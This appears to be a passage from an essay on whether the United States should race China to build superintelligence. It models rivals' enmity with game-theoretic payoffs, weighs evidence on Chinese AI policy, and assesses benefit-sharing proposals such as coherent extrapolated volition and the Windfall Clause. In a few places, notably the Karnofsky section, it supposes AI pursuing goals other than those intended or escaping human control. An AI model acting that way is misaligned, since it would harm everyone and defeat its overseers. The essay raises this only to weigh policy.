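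People often cite a rival's carelessness as another reason to dread its victory. The model treats carelessness separately from enmity, because e measures how bad a *safe* win by the rival would be. Suppose a state has no enmity but thinks its rival is careless. It expects the rival's AI to carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if the rival races alone and 45 percent if the rival wins a mutual race, while the corresponding risks for its own AI stay at 25 and 30 percent. If the rival races, the state should race too, because an even chance of keeping the technology out of more dangerous hands raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.625. But if the rival holds back, racing is worth only 0.75, compared with 0.9 for mutual restraint.

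So carelessness alone produces a trust dilemma here, and only enmity tempts a state to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word. An official who says China would be reckless has given a reason for inspections. To justify racing against a China that was holding back, the official would have to show that a safe Chinese victory would be very bad, or that China would be dangerous even while holding back.

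Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to take more care to reduce casualties. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, even if it is equally hostile to both.

### Better dead than Red

We can find someone's e by asking for the largest risk of catastrophe they would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. Victory with a risk r is worth 1 − r and defeat is worth 1 − e, so they should accept any risk smaller than e. If defeat is not certain, the limit is e multiplied by the probability of defeat. Katzke and Futerman's state, which accepts a 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 percent chance of Chinese domination, has an e of 1. With an e of 0.5 it would be indifferent, and with an e of 0.3 it would refuse any risk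 above 6 percent.

During the Cold War, some anti-communists said they would be "better dead than Red". Taken literally, this means an e above 1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) interpret the slogan more mildly, as the view that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war, which requires only that e be larger than the risk. They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, and call the result "global Russian roulette". Rendall and colleagues quote this warning to show how fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

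Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this attitude with that of Compton, who set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Even if the bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by only one percentage point, that limit implies an e of 0.0003. So someone can think very badly of a rival and still have a tiny e.

If e is above 1, a state that was sure to lose would rather cause a catastrophe than let its rival succeed, so it would have a reason to sabotage the rival's safety work. In the worked example, if e is above 2, both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so they have no shared interest for a treaty to protect. They prefer the race because restraint makes it more likely that the rival will win safely.

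The best defense of a very high e is that AI could make a tyranny permanent. People under an ordinary dictatorship can hope to outlive it, which is a reason to prefer it to death, but that reason is weaker if the dictatorship will never end. Even so, most people who live under dictators evidently prefer their lives to death. Someone who would rather die than submit may be admirable, but a government that acts on that preference makes the choice for everyone, including children, neutral countries and the rival's own people. An e close to 1 therefore needs an argument that nearly all the value of the future would be lost under the rival's rule.

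### Whether one number can be enough

Reducing tyranny, war, national pride and the value of freedom to a number between 0 and 1 may seem absurd, partly because nobody knows how a rival would use superintelligence. In the worked example, this uncertainty is less of a problem than it seems, because every payoff changes in a straight line with e, so an unsure state can use its average estimate. Suppose it sees a 90 percent chance that a victorious rival would be tolerable (e = 0.1) and a 10 percent chance that it would be monstrous (e = 0.95). The average is 0.185, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If the chance of a monstrous rival is 40 percent, the average is 0.44 and the state will want to race.

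The average isn't enough if e depends on how the race goes. A rival that won after years of threats and sabotage might treat the loser much worse than one that won after years of joint inspections. An analyst would then need a different e for each outcome, and the case for restraint would be stronger than it appears in the simple table. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a team's enmity may also vary from rival to rival, and Roussel and colleagues would like to add what each state believes about the other's beliefs. The same method works with these changes, though the arithmetic is harder.

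Rights and duties are a more serious difficulty. A government might believe that it has no right to raise the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent for people who never agreed to it. Lowering the payoff from racing would misrepresent this belief, because a large enough prize could then outweigh it. The analyst should instead remove racing from the government's options. The model can then show what the government would give up by keeping to the duty. If both governments have an e of 0.5 and the rival knows about the duty, the rival will race alone and the dutiful government will get 0.375. The payoffs don't determine whether it ought to accept that outcome, which is a moral question.

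A government's decision whether to race implies a comparison between extinction and tyranny, even though some people would refuse to make one. If the government accepts the risks in the worked example and races against a rival that it knows is holding back, it is acting as though e were above a third. But if it thinks that racing alone raises the danger only from 10 to 12 percent, any e above about 0.04 makes racing worthwhile. So we can't infer from a government's decision to race that it hates its rival, because it may just not believe the warnings. If officials had to state both e and their estimates of the risks, we could at least tell whether they disagreed with the advocates of restraint about China or about AI.

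## How the two questions get confused, and how to separate them

Few people who argue about racing with China say how much they dread a Chinese victory or how likely they think a catastrophe is. They usually infer a forecast from a moral judgment, or a moral judgment from a forecast, without stating the premise that would connect the two. They would often find that premise hard to defend.

### Four faulty steps

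Some people assume that AI will be safe in American hands because the United States is better than its rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as writing that the "real threat to AI safety" is letting any country but the United States "set the global standard". The assumption holds only if a country with good values can also control the AI it builds. Elections and courts make a government easier to correct, but they don't help its engineers determine whether a model will do as it is told. Bessent may have meant that American safety standards would be stricter than anyone else's. That would be a good reason if it were true, but checking it would require comparing the standards, and the president he serves has dismissed calls for guardrails.

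Others argue that a rival is bad and conclude that it is racing. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The same comments contrasted democratic American AI with the Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". The missing premise is that the Party is trying to build superintelligence first. A government can be cruel without trying to do that, and the United States raced to build the atomic bomb despite being fairly decent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission omitted the same premise in 2024 when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence that Beijing meant to use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage.

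The step from "racing is rational" to "racing is justified" is harder to notice because "have to" can express either idea. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, says that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and concludes, "We have to dominate and set the rule of law." Even if he is right about the choice and racing is America's best move, it doesn't follow that the United States may expose everyone else to the danger. Karp would also need the premise that a country may do whatever its interests require, which would justify China's racing too, or that the people at risk have somehow authorized the race.

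People who favor restraint also make a mistake when they assume that a rival will match it because it is right. Hardly anyone says this outright, but Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, comes close when she writes that "if the danger to the world order becomes clear, collaboration becomes more plausible". She says only "more plausible", and she appeals to states' interests as well as to what is right. Still, two governments in a prisoner's dilemma can both see the danger and race anyway. The argument holds only if they are in a trust dilemma instead and each can check what the other is doing.

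### Whether China is racing

The missing premise about China's intentions is the easiest to check. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, examined it in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes the same case, pointing out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the existing race to advanced AI is mostly between American companies.

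In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this up with "When the Chips Are Down", which studies how technology companies and investors have used the story. A co-author recounts much of it in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

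Companies have also used the story to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

Having a stake in a story is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Some people who tell this one sell nothing to the Pentagon. Biden administration officials, for example, told Axios privately that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organizations that appear to have shaped Biden's chip policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

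People also mean different things by a "race." Many Biden officials meant a contest to build advanced AI first, with a permanent winner. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America can win, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad. So one has to specify which race is meant before asking whether China is in it.

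China is plainly competing to spread its AI. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of cheap open-weight models that are easy to export. At home, officials concentrate on getting AI into every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the goal of Chinese policymakers was not to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he attributes the different emphasis partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry.

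Chinese planning documents fit this description. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit a country when they are widely used. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build advanced AI would require. Osaji notes that the five-year plan centralizes control over where data centers go, but choosing sites is a much smaller step than giving all the chips to one laboratory.

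There is evidence on the other side too. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) reports that in July 2017 China's State Council announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030, and that some Americans took this as the start of a new technological competition. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, three of China's leading AI developers, have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice shows a little of the secrecy one would expect in an arms race, although Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy around nuclear weapons.

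Chinese companies also want AI that improves itself, the part of the technology most likely to produce a runaway lead. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports both remarks and gives the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

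The same post describes a warning that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to the article, AI that went through an "intelligence explosion" might form aims that conflict with human expectations and might threaten humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down and may represent only the journal's view, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody in Beijing thinks about superintelligence. A few days later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting adds little detail.

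On the public evidence, the Chinese state is competing hard to use and export AI, and some Chinese companies are trying to build frontier models, but there is no sign of a government crash program to build superintelligence. This evidence is a better guide to what China is doing than to what it would like to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Beijing might choose differently if chips became plentiful.

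Even if China isn't racing, it could reach superintelligence first if the United States stopped for long enough. Chinese companies are months behind, and they would eventually overtake American companies that had stopped, just by pursuing ordinary commercial goals. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead therefore doesn't need to show that Beijing has a secret Manhattan Project for AI, but someone who wants it to speed up does need evidence of a similar effort, because a rival focused on putting AI into factories is less of a threat to the American lead.

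### Karnofsky's two frames

In his 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, written before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky tried to explain why people are so drawn to the question of who should win. He considers a future in which AI automates scientific research and sets off an explosion of new technology. People who take the "competition" frame think it matters most which governments and companies are in the lead when this happens. They might want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or at labs run by people they consider wise.

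People who take the "caution" frame care more about how advanced AI is developed. Karnofsky ranks AI that pursues its own goals as the worst outcome for this frame, followed by a scramble in which rival powers with extremely advanced technology try to outgrow or attack one another. It would be better if countries negotiated rules in advance, and best if they put off every irreversible step until people had had time to reflect on what they wanted. Someone with this frame might try to build trust between the great powers or discourage heavy investment in AI.

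Despite its name, the competition frame is mostly about who would use AI well, which is a question of fitness rather than strategy. The caution frame is more about strategy, since it concerns what rivalry drives people to do. Both frames lead to recommendations, so each needs some moral judgments and some forecasts.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition. He thought they get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding a disaster in which everyone loses, and that they tend to be too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up one's own side is also lucrative and exciting in a way that slowing down is not. And it is easier to imagine falling behind a frightening country than to imagine AI with the wrong goals, which sounds like science fiction.

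These explain why people might make a mistake, but they can't show that anyone has. A critic could list similar explanations for why people favor caution, such as the pleasure of feeling above national rivalry. Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames" and was unsure which was more helpful. He thought someone with the caution frame could still favor haste for a while, so that one country would have enough of a lead to slow down later. That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for racing.

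He thinks the choice between the frames should depend largely on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend. If it is easy, the winner will probably control what it builds, so it matters a great deal who wins. If it is very hard, a good winner may do no better than a bad one. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance that AI pursuing unintended goals would drastically damage the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent. A person's choice of frame may therefore depend more on how hard they think this engineering problem is than on how they feel about China.

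### Testing an argument for racing

Analysts have several ways of finding out which premise is doing the work in an argument. They can all be tried on this one:

> China is a dictatorship. If we slow down, it will build superintelligence first and rule the world. So we must go as fast as we can.

One test is to swap the names of the rivals. A Chinese official could say that if China slows down, the United States will build superintelligence first and rule the world. That claim is more plausible than the original, because the United States is ahead and its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance". Only the sentence about dictatorship no longer holds after the swap, so the case for wanting America to win depends entirely on it. The rest gives each side a reason to hurry, and each side's hurrying makes the other's fear more reasonable. Werner does much the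 same when she asks what Chinese leaders would do if they believed what American laboratories say about AI. They would logically try to catch up or, if they couldn't, to stop everyone's progress, perhaps by seizing Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

Diodotus used another test on the Athenians when he granted that Mytilene was guilty and asked what followed. Mateusz does something similar for AI by dividing the usual case for racing into four claims:

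- Some possible AI could let a superpower dominate the world.
- It would be good for the United States to be the first to have it, other things being equal.
- The United States can build it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to build it is America's best option even after other countries react.

Only the claim that American dominance would be good is a moral judgment, and Mateusz can doubt the other claims without disputing it. If we grant the sample argument that China is a dictatorship and that its victory would be terrible, then the United States has a strong reason to prevent that victory. But going as fast as possible may not be the best way to do so, since the government could also guard its laboratories against theft, restrict chips or negotiate. Mateusz adds that a country can finish a race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. The sample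 argument supports the claim that the United States would beat China, but not the claim that racing would leave it better off.

Varying the payoffs shows how much the advice depends on the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 85 percent chance of finishing first if it moves as fast as it can and a 70 percent chance if it takes more care. If it finishes first, its risk of causing a catastrophe is 20 percent if it hurried and 10 percent if it took care. If China finishes first, the risk is 20 percent either way. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as a catastrophe will care only about the chance of a safe American victory. That chance is 68 percent with hurrying and 63 percent with care, so the sample argument's advice is right for that person.

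Now suppose that taking care gives up less of the lead, leaving the United States with an 80 percent chance of finishing first. The chance of a safe American victory rises to 72 percent, and care becomes the better choice even though the moral judgment of China hasn't changed. Changing the moral judgment can have the same effect. If the probabilities are the original ones but a safe Chinese victory would be half as good as a safe American one, haste is worth 0.74 and care 0.75, on a scale where a safe American victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. So someone who favors haste and someone who favors care could be disagreeing about China's government or about the size of the lead, and they would have to compare their numbers to find out which.

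The last test is to remove every moral claim and argue from self-interest alone. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and his co-authors argue this way for a moratorium on superintelligence. They write that their argument "is not a moral appeal" and doesn't assume that states ought to put humanity's welfare ahead of their own position. If a selfish state would still choose to pause, nobody can dismiss the pause as idealism. They don't claim that the conditions for such a choice exist yet, and they admit that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that two states both wanted.

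Even if the rival in the sample argument weren't a dictatorship, a selfish American government would still have a reason to stay ahead, because it wouldn't want any other country to rule the world. But it would also have a reason to avoid causing an accident that destroys it. In Roussel's model, a state that is well ahead can have enough reason to slow down even while its rival races. So self-interest doesn't justify going "as fast as we can" either, unless the danger is small or the lead is easily lost.

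This test can't show that a policy is right. A selfish state might accept a race whose dangers fell mostly on other people. *The Selfish Moratorium* also goes too far when it says that moral arguments have consistently failed to affect strategy, because moral unease helped bring about the second vote on Mytilene.

None of the tests refutes the case for racing, which could still be right. But to argue for it better, an advocate would have to say how bad a Chinese victory would be, how much more likely a slower pace would make it, and how much danger the extra speed would add.

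### Whether the questions can be separated at all

One objection to separating the two questions is that payoffs already include values. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says the answer depends on whether you think the United States and China are in an existential struggle. Someone who thinks they are will see a race where someone else sees two countries selling software. A government's enmity toward its rival also changes its best move, so no strategic model of the contest can leave out moral opinions.

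But an analyst can record Beijing's fear of American dominance without sharing it, and some of the relevant facts don't depend on anyone's values. For example, the Chinese government either has or hasn't pooled its chips for one project, whether or not the analyst believes in an existential struggle.

A more serious objection is that moral talk changes what the rivals do. Werner argues that the more the West describes AI as a contest only one side can win, the more China feels it must catch up by any means, which then seems to prove the West right. Essays published in June by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) make a similar point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the idea of an arms race is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. If so, an official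 who calls China wicked and predicts that it will race may help make that prediction come true.

The direct evidence for this is thin. Samm Sacks of the research organization New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One would expect such a remark if American talk of a race mattered, but it comes from only one person. Werner also mentions that China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. By then the United States had been restricting China's chip supply for more than a year, which would have been reason enough for the fund regardless of what Americans were saying. China also set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 before most of the American talk of a race began.

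Experiments can separate the effect of words from the effect of policies, at least on the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles. One urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to the common good of humanity. Everyone then rated a proposal to invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and a proposal to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

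On average, people weakly agreed with both proposals, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated. The articles barely changed their preferences, though people who had read about the danger of war favored cooperation over military investment more clearly than the other groups. This suggests that a single message doesn't move people much. The result can't show whether talk of a race matters in itself, because even the control group had just heard that one was beginning. Attitudes in 2018 may also be a poor guide to attitudes now, and the self-fulfilling prophecy is mainly about officials in Beijing, whom nobody has surveyed this way.

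If the talk does matter, its effects are part of the strategic question and don't change the answer to the moral one. An official can ask whether the Chinese government is repressive, and then ask separately what will happen if she makes a speech about it. Werner keeps the two questions apart. She believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but she also thinks that American laboratories are making the world more dangerous by saying so.

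The objection does rule out forecasts that treat China's behavior as fixed. China's choices depend partly on what Americans do and perhaps on what they say, so anyone who predicts that China will race should also state what they assume about the United States. "China will race even if we offer a verified pause" and "China will race if we announce that we intend to dominate it" are very different predictions, and people often cite evidence for the second as if it supported the first.

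## Fair shares as a way to weaken the race

In addition to a pause, the United States and China could each promise that if it builds advanced AI first, the other will get a share of the gains. If both believed the promise, each would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to race. A good answer to the normative question of what counts as a fair share might also help with the strategic question of whether a share would calm a rival.

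### How much sharing it takes

In the worked game, when each state valued a rival's safe victory at half its own (e = 0.5), racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose the two states now agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. Because each state values anything in its rival's hands at half what it would be worth in its own, the transfer lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.83 and raises the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.67. Losing is now worth 80 percent as much as winning, so e has fallen to 0.2.

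| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.525 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Winner gives up a third** | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.525 | Trust dilemma |

Sharing doesn't change the payoffs from mutual restraint or mutual racing, because each state is as likely to give up the share as to receive it. But if one state holds back, sharing makes racing worth less to the other than holding back too. Each state would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need ways to check that neither is secretly building superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman call a verification regime.

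Larger shares would weaken the race further. If the winner gave up more than two-fifths of the prize, a state would do best to hold back whatever its rival did. With an even split, neither state would care who won.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Splitting the gains doesn't settle what a superintelligence should aim for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that it should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Fred's "volition" is the wish behind his request. To extrapolate it, the AI would work out what Fred would want if he learned the facts, thought for longer and outgrew the desires he is ashamed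 of.

The AI would do this for everyone alive and act only where the results largely agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, notes that nearly everyone would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

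He also denied that the builders had earned the right to decide. He wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else."

Yudkowsky's case for including everyone begins with a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky asks what a third party would advise a programmer to do about Dennis. The adviser can't ask for the world himself, because Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's name from the advice. Hardly anyone would then recommend giving the world to Dennis.

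Yudkowsky applies the same test to an extreme case, in which al-Qaeda programmers know how to control a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an. They would do better to tell him to work out what he would think if he were wiser, and to include the whole world rather than only his own side, which is also what he would want them to do.

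In Arbital's simpler version of the argument, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, and needs Carol's support. Carol has no reason to prefer Alice's wishes unless they are closer to her own, and even then she would rather the AI included hers too. Arbital therefore calls including everyone the "obvious Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because it stands out.

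One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's first instructions. If the United States and China would both give a superintelligence this goal, a safe victory by either would lead to much the same future, and e would be close to zero. But Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether projects would still have anything to fight over, even after setting aside those run by people like Dennis and those too reckless to doubt themselves.

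The argument shows that Alice can't win over outsiders by praising her own values, but it doesn't show that she needs to win them over. A government with a decisive advantage could ignore everyone else. The argument is strongest while the outcome is uncertain and each side has to imagine living under the other's AI.

Equal weight for every living person is also probably not the obvious point of agreement. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that others might propose weighting people by their present influence, or including everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also take away most of the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. This is a good objection, because the people who could start a race would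 lose most from equality.

Developers also couldn't use the idea soon. Arbital calls it far too complicated for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends first building a system limited to particular tasks. Whoever controlled that system would hold great power in the meantime, so rivals would have to trust a promise to implement the idea later.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could share money without first agreeing on what goals a superintelligence should have. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a historic breakthrough could produce them. A separate body would spend the money for humanity's benefit and could sue a company that didn't pay.

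In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060 would owe about $488 billion.

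O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies pledge a share of their windfall to good causes, mainly to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs to AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines how such a pledge would affect a race. It adds the pledge to the Armstrong model and finds that it affects companies' choices only by shrinking e. If a company pledges a share τ of the prize, e falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is the value the company thinks is lost when the money goes to good causes, measured on the same scale as e.

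In an earlier example from the Armstrong model, a leader ahead by 0.2 had to run a 60 percent risk of disaster to stay in front when e was 0.5. If d is 0.3, a pledge of 68 percent lowers e to 0.2, and the leader can take full precautions. Its expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.40 to about 0.80, even though it gives away most of the prize, because it no longer has to risk disaster.

A leader already far enough ahead to take full precautions would gain nothing by signing. The model's pledge also takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so a single company could block it.

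The payments in the illustrative contract are probably too small to have much effect on a race. Suppose two companies were playing the worked game at e = 0.5 and valued donated money as much as their own. The winner would have to give away more than a third of the prize to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and 60 percent to bring e down to 0.2. Under the illustrative rates, a company would give away a third of its profits only if it earned about 19 percent of world output, and it could never give away as much as 60 percent.

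Investors would be harder to persuade to accept higher rates, and might move their money to companies that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and offer new investors a prior claim on the profits. They also argue that American law allows directors to sign because the small chance of windfall profits keeps the expected cost low. They warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the prospect of a windfall became clearer. Anthropic now has public shareholders, many of whom presumably hope for enormous profits.

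### Sharing between states

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, notes that the money could cross borders, unlike most tax revenue. It suggests that this might make competition between countries for AI's benefits less hostile. Governments could also share medicines, computing power or access to models.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats such sharing as a way to persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. It also describes a proposed international organization that would certify countries that met safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, most other countries would have a strong reason to join too. The threat of trade restrictions would be much weaker against a superpower that already had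 the best AI.

Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits with China once it had clearly lost would do little to discourage China from racing unless Beijing knew about the offer and believed it beforehand.

Sharing wealth also does little to reassure a government that mainly fears domination. Suppose a state's e of 0.5 consists of 0.1 for lost wealth and 0.4 for fear of what the winner would do to it. Even if sharing removed the entire loss of wealth, e would be about 0.4, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. To lower e further, the states would have to share power. For example, they might each hold a veto over military uses, or divide the computers so that the system could run only with both governments' consent.

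A veto would also let either government block uses that would help the other, and it would protect governments rather than their citizens. Katzke and Futerman's worry that superintelligence would give its controllers too much power at home applies just as much if Washington and Beijing control it together.

### A joint project

Countries could remove the contest by building advanced AI together. The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the mines. It would also inspect and license other atomic work. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect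 a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

An AI version might put the largest data centers under an international body, share their output among the members and forbid rival projects. If it worked, no single country would win. But members would have to agree on the order of the steps. The United States would want inspectors in China before giving up its lead, while China would want the United States to give up its lead before China opened its laboratories.

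Rendall and colleagues say such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a monopoly on the largest data centers might not last.

### Whether the winner would pay

A company or state has a reason to promise a share before the race, when it might lose, but that reason disappears once it has won. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might restrain a company, but no court could force a state with a decisive advantage to pay.

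*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies would rarely want to withdraw from a pledge as they learned who was ahead. This is reassuring about how companies would behave during the race, but it doesn't show that the winner would pay afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists only "soft-commitments" to share benefits among the ways to reduce racing, on the grounds that hard commitments are likely to be technically infeasible.

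A promise to share the prize can help even if the winner might break it. In the worked game, a promise to give up a third of the prize still produces a trust dilemma if both states see more than a 60 percent chance that the winner will honor it, even a winner who cheated by racing. If a cheater would keep everything, racing alone is worth 0.75 again, more than the 0.675 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A state that has just broken its promise to hold back may well break its promise to share, so some of the sharing should happen before the race is over. For example, rivals could exchange shares in their companies or put some of their computers under joint control.

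### Whether the powerful would dominate the bargain

A state that expects to win has little reason to accept an equal share. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a race with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the full gains are worth 1, racing is worth 0.63 to the leader and 0.07 to the other state. The leader would do better in a careful joint project with a 10 percent risk only if its share of the gains were over 70 percent. The weaker state would benefit from any share above about 8 percent. An equal split would fail, while a split of 75 to 25 would leave both states better off and make everyone safer, though it is hard to call that split fair.

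The usual remedy is to agree on shares before anyone knows who will win. This might still work among the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. It is probably too late for the United States and China, since both know which of them has more chips.

Threats can distort a bargain too. One way to combine everyone's values is to have people bargain from a baseline where, without a deal, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that negotiations should not start from this baseline. Suppose 1 percent of people would, as dictator, create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99 percent would then give up the whole future to avoid a 1 percent chance of hell.

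### Whether equal shares reward people who did nothing

Most people have never trained a model or invested in an AI company, so equal shares may seem unfair to those who have. One reply is that far more people contributed to AI than this suggests. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes sharing profits as compensation for the human work and creativity behind AI, including the centuries of effort that went into its training data. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public has paid for basic research and the education of engineers.

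These contributions support a claim to some share, but not an equal one, because a novelist contributes more to a language model than someone who has never published anything. A better argument for equal shares is that everyone bears the risk. A catastrophe would kill farmers who have never used a computer as well as the engineers, and the farmers have never been paid for bearing that risk.

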